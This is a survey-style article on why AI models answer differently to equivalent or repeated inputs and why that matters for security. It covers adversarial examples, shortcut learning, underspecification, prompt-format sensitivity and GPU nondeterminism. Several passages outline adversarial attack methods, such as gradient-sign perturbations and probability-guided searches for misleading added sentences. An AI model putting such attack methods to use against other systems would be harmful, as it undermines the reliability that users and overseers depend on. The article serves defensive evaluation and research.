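# Inconsistent behaviour of AI systems across similar inputs as a security concern

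## What inconsistent behaviour means and when it is a security problem

An AI system behaves inconsistently when it gives different answers, or takes different actions, in situations that a person would call the same. Image classifiers, chatbots, and programs that use chatbots to act on a user's behalf all do this. Even repeating a request exactly sometimes gives a different result. This is a security problem because people predict what a system will do from what it did before, and an adversary can look for cases where those predictions fail.

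*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) gives an example from a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and replies in words. The model answers "yes" to a question about butterflies in a photograph. Shifting the picture two pixels to the left, a change a person can barely see, turns the answer into "no", and so does rewording the question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

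The photograph and its shifted copy are *equivalent inputs*, which means that their differences should not change the right answer or action, according to a stated rule or expert judgement. A system shows *input inconsistency* when it behaves differently on equivalent inputs, and *repeat inconsistency* when it behaves differently after running exactly the same input again. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to an input, such as the shift or the rewording.

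Researchers do not agree on what "consistency" covers. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) credits Elazar and colleagues with the first formal definition for language models, which requires only that prompts with the same meaning produce equivalent outputs. A survey, *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), also includes avoiding contradictions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" only for repeated runs and puts rewordings, such as a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", under "robustness".

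### Alike for which task?

Whether two inputs are equivalent depends on the task. Shifting a picture by two pixels is irrelevant to someone counting the butterflies in it, but it may matter to a program that computes a target's coordinates from the same picture.

Judging whether two inputs should get the same answer can take a lot of work, especially in medicine. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) swapped the patient's gender in case descriptions and asked whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests. They first removed every case that involved ovarian or prostate cancer, pregnancy, menstruation or a gender-relevant organ, because the swap could change the right answer in those cases. On the remaining cases, four language models (GPT-4 and three others, all old by now) changed their recommendations more than human readers did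 when either the gender or the writing style changed.

The human readers, 36 medical students, reacted more strongly when a language model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. This may not count as inconsistency. Gourabathina and colleagues concede that the new formats may hide or play down clinical information, and a reader is right to change a recommendation because a symptom no longer appears.

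Sometimes a rule establishes more firmly that two inputs are equivalent. If a programmer rewrites code so that it looks different but does the same thing, the two versions are equivalent by construction for someone looking for security flaws, though not for someone trying to identify the author by coding style. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), such rewrites lowered language models' score for reasoning about vulnerabilities by 26.7% under a basic prompt, and by 14.5% when the prompt drew on CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

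### Consistent is not the same as right

Suppose a user shows four image classifiers ten slightly different photographs of one truck. The numbers are invented.

| System | Its ten answers | Right | What testing turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | "truck" every time | 10 | Nothing to fix |
| Consistent and wrong | "bus" every time | 0 | The first photograph exposes the error |
| Erratic, mostly right | "truck" nine times, "bus" once | 9 | A single test will probably pass |
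| Erratic, mostly wrong | "truck" three times, otherwise "bus", "crane" or "tractor" | 3 | Failure shows early, but without a pattern |

The second system is less accurate than the third but in some ways easier to manage. One photograph with a known answer is enough to reveal the fault, an engineer can reproduce it at will, and until someone repairs it the user can send everything labelled "bus" to a human, although this means checking real buses too. A single test misses the third system's error nine times in ten, so the user may never learn that "bus" is the label to check. Rabanser and colleagues take the same preference from aviation and nuclear engineering, where engineers prefer failures they can foresee to rarer ones that nobody can anticipate. But someone still has to test trucks to find a stable error, and an adversary who learns of it can rely on it.

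A model can also be 100% consistent and still be useless. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) describes a small model, Electra, that was supposed to decide whether two sentences mean the same but answered "equivalent" every time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a milder form of this among smaller language models. The more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), perhaps because they repeat one answer, often a wrong one, whatever the wording. Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together (0.79).

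A stable accuracy score can hide inconsistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions and put them to 13 models. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5%, yet for up to 23% of questions the usual outcome across the rewordings differed from the outcome on the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 got 80.6% right in the original wording and 82.1% right by majority vote across the wordings. The outcome changed on 12.7% of the problems, but accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

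The newest of those models is GPT-4.1, and newer evidence is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, some as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that sensitivity to paraphrase still varies a lot between models, with modest improvement in the latest. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in how often four models made one kind of choice across 262 paraphrased questions, one of which asks whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. But the overall rate can stay the same when changes in individual answers cancel out, as they did for GPT-3.5.

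### From scores to an answer

A classifier computes a score for each possible label, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software around it then reports the most probable label or raises an alarm when some probability passes a threshold. A small change in probability can therefore change the output. If "truck" has a probability of 0.51 and "bus" has 0.49, moving 0.02 from "truck" to "bus" changes the label. Near-ties do not explain all instability, however. In the butterfly study, it came from large jumps in probability, not small movements around 0.5.

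A language model is a classifier that runs repeatedly. Its labels are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then scores every token again with the longer text as its input. An early difference therefore affects the tokens that follow. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) gives an example in which a subtle change in a photograph's exposure left the opening of a model's reply unchanged. The two replies first differed where one had "a new task" and the other had "another task", which mean nearly the same thing, and they ended by predicting different actions.

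*Temperature* controls how much randomness goes into each pick. With scores $s_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of $T=1$ are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to about 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and falls to about 0.51 at $T=2$. At $T=0$, the formula no longer applies, and the software takes the most probable token.

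Setting a model's temperature to zero does not eliminate inconsistency between repeated runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available, and the outcomes still varied. They attributed this to the way servers carry out the arithmetic.

A changed answer after a rewording proves little, since the answer might have changed anyway. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) separates the effect of rewording from chance variation. It gave three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each medical dilemma ten times in identical wording, to measure how often their answers changed by chance. It then paraphrased the phrases that expressed the patient's values, and finally reversed those values, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred B. Only flips beyond the chance baseline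 count as input inconsistency. The reversed version guards against the Electra problem, because a model that takes the patient's values into account should change its answer there.

An *agent* is a language model that acts in several steps through tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Each added step is another point where two runs can diverge. If two runs have a 98% chance of agreeing at each of 20 steps, they agree on the whole path only about two times in three. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary their order. They also argue that the tolerable amount of inconsistency depends on who checks the result, so an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

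### Accidents, adversaries and misleading tests

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 44 miles per hour in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software had classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact, as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle again at 4.2 seconds. The label switched back and forth several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, then changed to bicycle, to "other" and, with 1.2 seconds left, back to bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It did not place her fully in the car's path until the last change.

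Even a consistent wrong label might not have saved her, because whenever the software kept the label "vehicle" for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Other safeguards also failed. The software was designed to delay emergency braking by one second, and the human operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking down while her phone streamed a television show. Still, Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

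Organisations' existing safeguards may not catch such failures. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue and often come with an admission of ignorance. Casinos rotate dealers and surgical teams count instruments because they know which mistakes to expect. Language models' errors are more scattered and are worded as confidently as correct answers. The difference is one of degree, and Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that people's answers to opinion polls also depend on the wording.

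An adversary does not wait for the unlucky input. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured the difference for DINOv2, a large image model. A one-pixel shift in a random direction changed its label for 2.4% of images. When an adversary could choose the direction, the share was about 6.5%, and at a shift size of nine pixels the two figures were 4.1% and 15.8%. (Random shifts used to do far more damage: *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) put the chance of a changed answer at nearly 30% under some protocols.)

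The gap can be much wider with text. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and report a probability for each. They added background sentences that did not change the correct answer. One sentence, written without any target in mind, moved 2 to 8% of initially correct decisions to a particular wrong option. A search that used the reported probabilities as a guide and could try up to 64 additions per decision moved 61 to 73%. Human judges found that 91.6% of a sample of the successful additions were natural and contained nothing that should have changed the answer. At least three of the four systems are built on small models, so the percentages may not hold for the largest ones. The gap between the rates with and without search is more important than the exact percentages, because it means that a low failure rate in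 ordinary use is weak evidence of safety under attack.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Fixing a model against one such example leaves it vulnerable to others. A researcher in a news release from the US standards institute NIST (2026) therefore says defenders should aim to keep searching for weaknesses until finding a new one costs more than attackers can afford.

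Testing should reveal both problems before anyone relies on the system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which discusses military systems, notes that mechanical equipment typically fails in predictable and repeatable ways, while an AI system's failures can depend on context. An AI system can therefore pass a test and still fail in contexts the test did not include. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), shifting the picture changed a vision-language model's answer at least once for roughly one image in six, and padding or cropping it did so for about the same share. When rotations, text overlays and the other harmless edits were included, the share was 37.6%. A test limited to shifts would have missed more than half of the affected images, and all of these variations occur in operation.

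A tester cannot try every possible input. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which covers image models of the kind that classify military vehicles and vessels, describes the possible pictures as essentially unlimited, so an evaluation can only measure behaviour on a finite sample. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with traditional systems, where engineers can model the possible states and sometimes prove that a property holds. No such proof is available for AI systems, and test results justify considerably less confidence. Tests can support claims only about a system's *operating conditions*, the range of situations in which it has been tested and is allowed to run. Defining that range is harder for a buyer than for the developer, because a buyer may know little about the training data and so cannot easily tell which situations it doesn't cover.

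## Why inputs that look alike to people get different answers

A neural network receives a picture as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, and uses a formula to compute a score for each label. Training adjusts the formula's coefficients, called *weights*, until the formula gives mostly right answers on a set of examples. Standard training does not check whether the formula treats two inputs alike when a person would, and this leads to several kinds of inconsistency.

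### Small changes that add up

A *decision boundary* separates the inputs a classifier gives one label from those it gives another. A tiny change to an input near a boundary can flip the answer. Even clear pictures that a classifier labels with high confidence usually lie close to a boundary, as one would expect of a blurred picture that could show a truck or a bus.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

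$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose a positive score means "truck" and a negative one means "bus". If someone changes every feature by at most $e$, the score can shift by at most

$$e \sum_i |w_i|$$

An attacker gets the full shift from "truck" towards "bus" by lowering every feature with a positive weight in the "truck" score and raising every feature with a negative one. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and the weights average 0.01 in size. Changing each pixel by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice, can lower the "truck" score by up to 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0, for example from 0.5 to −0.5. If the "bus" score is fixed at 0, the probability of "truck" then falls from about 0.62 to 0.38. A picture with more pixels allows a larger total shift for the same change to each pixel.

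Random changes of the same size do much less because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each of the 10,000 pixels goes up or down by 0.01, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. The network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly after crafted changes about a sixteenth as large.

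Modern networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Their *fast gradient sign method* calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. In a linear model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so high confidence does not mean that an input is far from a boundary. A person could see these changes but still read the digits. For one photograph, changing the pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record changed the label.

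A later test contradicted the strict version of the linear explanation. *Explaining and Harnessing* assumes that the network's formula is linear near a given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the formula, and that the formula bends more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Linearity therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though small contributions may well add up in real networks, since a line with many bends can still climb steadily.

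### Shortcuts

The arithmetic explains how small changes can move a score, but not why a network gives weight to the wrong things. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures to *shortcuts*, rules that work on data like the training data but fail elsewhere.

Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the first test, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures indicated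 that the researchers wanted the network to use shape.

The same thing happens with real photographs. Image classifiers have recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". A system for detecting pneumonia did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make a reasonable guess. Two X-rays of the same lungs from different hospitals are equivalent to a doctor, but they differ in the detail this system relied on.

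More data does not necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many shortcuts reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass, so they persist in very large datasets.

Sometimes the training data lacks certain conditions. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written about US Air Force systems, gives the example of a model trained without data from freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold. It also warns of gradual changes, such as dirt on a sensor or a changing landscape in satellite images. An update to a sensor's software can also change the data enough to affect the model, although an operator may see no difference in the picture.

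### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Classifiers rely on some cues that people can see once someone points them out, such as grass or a metal token. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers also rely on patterns that people cannot see but that do help to predict the label.

Their definitions cover a task with two labels, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ turns a picture $x$ into a number. It is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, so that on average

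$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful *non-robust* feature helps predict the label, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features equally, because it only measures whether a feature helps predict the label.

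To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each photograph almost invisibly until a standard network gave it a different label, then saved it with that label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

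A network that had learned nothing useful would get about 10% right, and normal training gives 95.3%. The new network got 63.3% right when the experimenters picked the false labels at random. They also tried a fixed scheme, in which every dog, for instance, was labelled "cat". A network that had learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs "cats" and fail, but the network trained this way still got 43.7% right. The fixed scheme is the stronger evidence, because with random labels a small part of the accuracy could come from traces of visible features.

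Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant network uses. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was also considerably resistant to attack.

### Geometry, data or too little data

Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Some blame geometry, because an attacker can combine small changes across an input's thousands of dimensions. Others blame too little training data, which leads the network to learn accidents of its sample. Ilyas and colleagues blame patterns in the data that do predict the right answer but that small changes can disrupt.

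Accidents of the training sample cannot fully explain why inputs that look alike get different answers. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of digit images into two halves, trained networks on each, and found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled a network trained on the other half. Between different types of digit classifier trained on the same data, the success rate ranged from 2% to 87%. The mislabelled-picture experiment supports the same conclusion, because accidents of one sample would not help a network classify new photographs. Neither result rules out that a network needs more examples to learn a rule that resists attack than one that is merely accurate.

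A purely geometric explanation does not easily account for the results with the rebuilt training pictures. The network trained on them was much harder to fool, even though they had as many pixels as the originals and the training method was the same. Ilyas and colleagues combine geometry with data. In their mathematical model, vulnerability arises when the attacker's measure of a small change differs from the one implied by the data, so a change that is tiny in pixels is large in terms of the features that predict the label.

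Ilyas and colleagues' account has critics too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are less alien than they seem, because they respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the usefulness of non-robust features, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to cause the problem.

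Most plausibly, several causes operate together, and there is good experimental evidence that fragile features are one of them in image classifiers. The cause matters in practice. If two networks have learned the same fragile features, an attacker can prepare an attack on one and use it on the other, whereas a blind spot in one set of weights may disappear when the developer retrains the model.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

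Retraining can also introduce new inconsistencies without changing the test score. Training is *underspecified* when it could produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. The stars and moons example is a simple case, since rules based on shape, size and position all passed the ordinary test.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the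 ordinary pictures was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The copies also disagreed about individual pictures. On ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object, two copies gave different answers about 25% of the time. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in unusual settings, they disagreed 51% of the time. Among 30 copies of a larger model trained on much more data, the figures were lower, at 9% and 25%.

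D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical systems when they trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies had similar confidence on pictures from the familiar cameras but markedly different confidence on pictures from the new one.

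Retraining a network with new seeds helps to distinguish underspecification from a shortcut that the data rewards. Under underspecification, the data does not determine which rule the network learns, so the copies fail in different ways; if they all fail in the same way, the data probably rewards the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink contained real information about the doctors' judgement, so a network that maximises its score on such data should use it, whatever its seed.

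A retrained model may match its predecessor on the standard test and still react differently to snow, pixelation or a new camera.

### Prompt format and wording

Language models process text as tokens. Changing a colon to a dash or a capital to a small letter can change the tokens, and therefore the model's calculations, even though a person would ignore the difference. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and analyses it with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. This resembles the linear case above, except that the change is to the wording instead of the pixels.

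In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how prompt format affected the accuracy of models that are now old. They used rules to generate equivalent formats that differed in details such as the separator between "Passage" and the text, or whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points in a search over 320 formats.

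Format could even change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least as much in a different format about 14% of the time. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so no single format was fair to all models.

Some of this sensitivity came from how the answers were marked. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 different templates. One common marking method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed answers, without using its full reply. Under that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When a second language model judged whether the full replies were right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points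 to about 0.5.

Even with better marking, individual answers were not stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the reply was either right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the outcome, and that share rose to 48% on a benchmark of very hard science questions. These changes did not show up in the averages, as was also the case in the rewording experiments by Faghih and colleagues. The replies came from Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, neither of which was a leading model even in 2025.

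There are two further reasons not to dismiss format effects as bad marking. First, a language model that acts as judge may also react to the wording of its instructions, a problem that *JudgeSense* (2026) aims to measure. Second, a formatting fault that causes a marking failure can also cause a failure in use. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 replies from four models and found that accuracy differences between formats depended strongly on whether software could extract an answer from the reply. A human reader can overlook a missing bracket, but a program that requires a command in a fixed format may stop or do the wrong thing.

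Newer models vary in how much the format of their instructions affects them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared how well models followed instructions written as plain text, prose or a table. In two demanding settings, format changed scores by at most 2.5 percentage points for Claude Haiku, Sonnet 5 and two Qwen models. Gemini Flash lost 18.1 points in one of those settings when the instructions were in prose. An average over all five models would have hidden this weakness.

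*AlienBench* (2026) includes some of the newest models, though on a creative task. Each model described an alien creature ten times under each of six wordings, and the benchmark scored how far the creature departed from familiar designs. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07 under the original wording and between 2.13 and 5.07 under the other five. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra under the original wording (4.26) but lower when the prompt said the creature had "evolved" on its planet (4.50 against 5.07). Chance may explain part of this, since each average covers only ten replies. "Evolved" is also a hint about the creature, so the wordings are not fully equivalent.

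Vague requests may be part of the cause. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) produced ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and had a Qwen model answer the originals and variants, 132,000 prompts in all. Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less. A prompt such as "Check the inputs" could mean checking the type of data or whether the values make sense, while "Validate function parameters" leaves less room for interpretation. When Xie and colleagues made prompts more specific, the variation in scores on programming tasks fell by 40.7%, which supports a causal link between vagueness and inconsistency. The correlation between average score and variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores were capped at 100 and an instruction averaging near 100 cannot vary much. Some variants also added ambiguity on purpose, and a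 changed answer to an ambiguous request is not necessarily a fault.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that training models to follow instructions raises their average scores but leaves their sensitivity to prompts largely intact. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that the source of this sensitivity has partly changed, because newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples in the prompt but may react to the requested output format, the available tools or the way a conversation is divided into turns.

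### Order, language and earlier conversation

The order of information can affect a model's answer even when it is logically irrelevant. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the more specific of two premises first raised Code Llama 13B's score on one kind of inference from 0% to about 80%. The same change made GPT-4 Turbo worse. Both models are old, but the results show that no order is safe for every model.

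Part of the explanation is that a language model writes from left to right. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models do best when the premises appear in the order the reasoning uses them, and that performance drops by over 30% otherwise. It also notes that when a prompt demands the conclusion first, the model commits to an answer before writing the reasoning. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises reduced fallacies in most of the models it tested, and compared this with similar order effects in human reasoning.

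The order of answer options matters most when there are many of them. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list. Reordering four options reduced accuracy only a little, but with ten options many models became much less accurate. Size helped only slightly. A model with 27 billion parameters lost about 3 points less than one with 2.2 billion. This is a concern for agents that choose among hundreds of tools.

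Some models rarely change their answer when the options are reordered. *Maya a1* (2026) tested this by moving each option through every position in the list. Gemma 4, a general language model with 31 billion parameters, changed its choice on at most 2.4% of the items in any of three small test sets. Laya, a specialised decision model, changed its choice on 31.7% of the items in one set of 82. Maya-v1, a related model, did so on 2.4% of the same items, and on none after a redesign that lays out the options in parallel. These lists had only three or five options, so Gemma's result may not extend to long ones.

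*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes models that solve a problem regardless of the order of its rules but form different internal representations for different orders. Correct answers in every order therefore do not prove that a model treats the orders alike.

There is less evidence on whether a model answers consistently across languages. Models often score differently on the English and Spanish versions of a test, and *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) attributes part of the gap to how the answer options are worded. A model that can answer a question may still give a low probability to an awkward translation of the correct answer. Scoring each option by its best paraphrase narrowed the gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 points on one family of science questions. The remaining gap could reflect real differences in the model's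 ability in each language.

The input also includes the earlier conversation, so a remark about the user's education or a wrong guess at the answer can affect the reply to a later question. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this instability in models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can produce the same wrong answer, so a single failure rarely identifies the cause. A classifier that misses a truck in the snow may have learned a shortcut, or training may have happened to produce, out of many possible models, one that handles snow badly. The most informative experiments change one thing and keep everything else fixed. Anyone who can send inputs and read the outputs can run most of these experiments, but comparing retrained copies requires the developer's help. A trigger that someone planted during training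 can also look like an ordinary shortcut from outside.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes when the same input runs again | Random sampling or server arithmetic | Repeat the identical input many times and use that flip rate as the baseline for all other tests |
| Small random changes flip the answer, and the top two labels have similar probabilities | The input lies near a decision boundary | Compare flip rates for inputs with small and large gaps between the top two probabilities |
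| A crafted change flips a confident answer, but random changes of the same size do not | Small contributions that add up, often through non-robust features | Try the crafted inputs on separately trained models: if they fail too, suspect shared features; if not, a blind spot in one set of weights |
| The answer follows the background, camera or hospital | A shortcut | Keep the object and change the background, then keep the background and remove the object |
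| An updated model has the same test score but fails on different unusual inputs | Underspecification | Train several copies that differ only in their seed and see whether they fail differently; identical failures suggest a shortcut that the data rewards |
| The score changes with the format, but the replies look right to a reader | Rigid marking or failed extraction of the answer | Have people mark the same replies again |
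| The choice follows an option's place in the list | Order sensitivity | Move every option through every position without changing its wording |
| Answers vary under a vague request and settle under a specific one | Several reasonable interpretations | Ask people what each wording means; if they disagree, the inputs were not equivalent |

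## Why the same input can give different outputs

Repeat inconsistency in language models, which persists even at a temperature of zero, comes mostly from the software and hardware that run the model. Two identical requests can part at any of these stages:

| Stage | What can differ | What would keep it the same |
|---|---|---|
| The provider matches the request to a model | The version or hidden instructions behind the model's name | A fixed version whose identity the user can check |
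| A machine takes the request | The chips, the software and the number format | The same hardware, software and format |
| The chips process it alongside other requests | The order in which they add numbers | Arithmetic that does not depend on the other requests |
| The software picks each token | The random number behind the pick | A recorded random state |
| An agent uses a tool | The web page, database or clock it reads | A recorded copy of the tool's output |

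### Random picks

At temperatures above zero, the software picks each token by a weighted random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent whose next token determines how it handles a refund request. The agent looks up the order with a probability of 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks for clarification with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. The software lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a number. A draw of 0.5 lands in the first segment, so the agent looks up the order, while a draw of 0.99 lands in the last segment and the agent denies the request. About one customer in fifty gets a refusal, while most others with the same request get a lookup.

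The draws come from a *pseudo-random number generator*, a formula that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value, the *seed*. An operator who records the seed and keeps everything else fixed can reproduce a sampled reply exactly. This takes some care on a busy server, because a request can move between slots during processing. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the generator to the request instead of the slot, so the request keeps its own sequence when it moves.

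### Rounding and the order of addition

At temperature zero there is no draw, so the remaining differences must come from the scores themselves. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. In general, for such numbers,

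$$(a+b)+c \neq a+(b+c)$$

A model computes a token's score using a very large number of additions like these, so doing them in a different order can change the score slightly.

A graphics processor (GPU) divides work among many cores and can add up their results in whatever order the cores finish, but the calculations that produce a language model's reply do not normally use that method. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He rejected this common explanation for why the order of addition changes. He multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results down to the last bit.

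According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine the parts. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a small batch computes (a+b)+(c+d) and a large one computes a+b+c+d from left to right. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user controls only one of them, and the others depend on how busy the server is.

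### How a rounding error becomes a different text

Most rounding errors have no effect on the text, because the most probable token stays the most probable. They can change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question and the same preceding text, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software chose the most probable token each time, so the two outputs differed from that point on.

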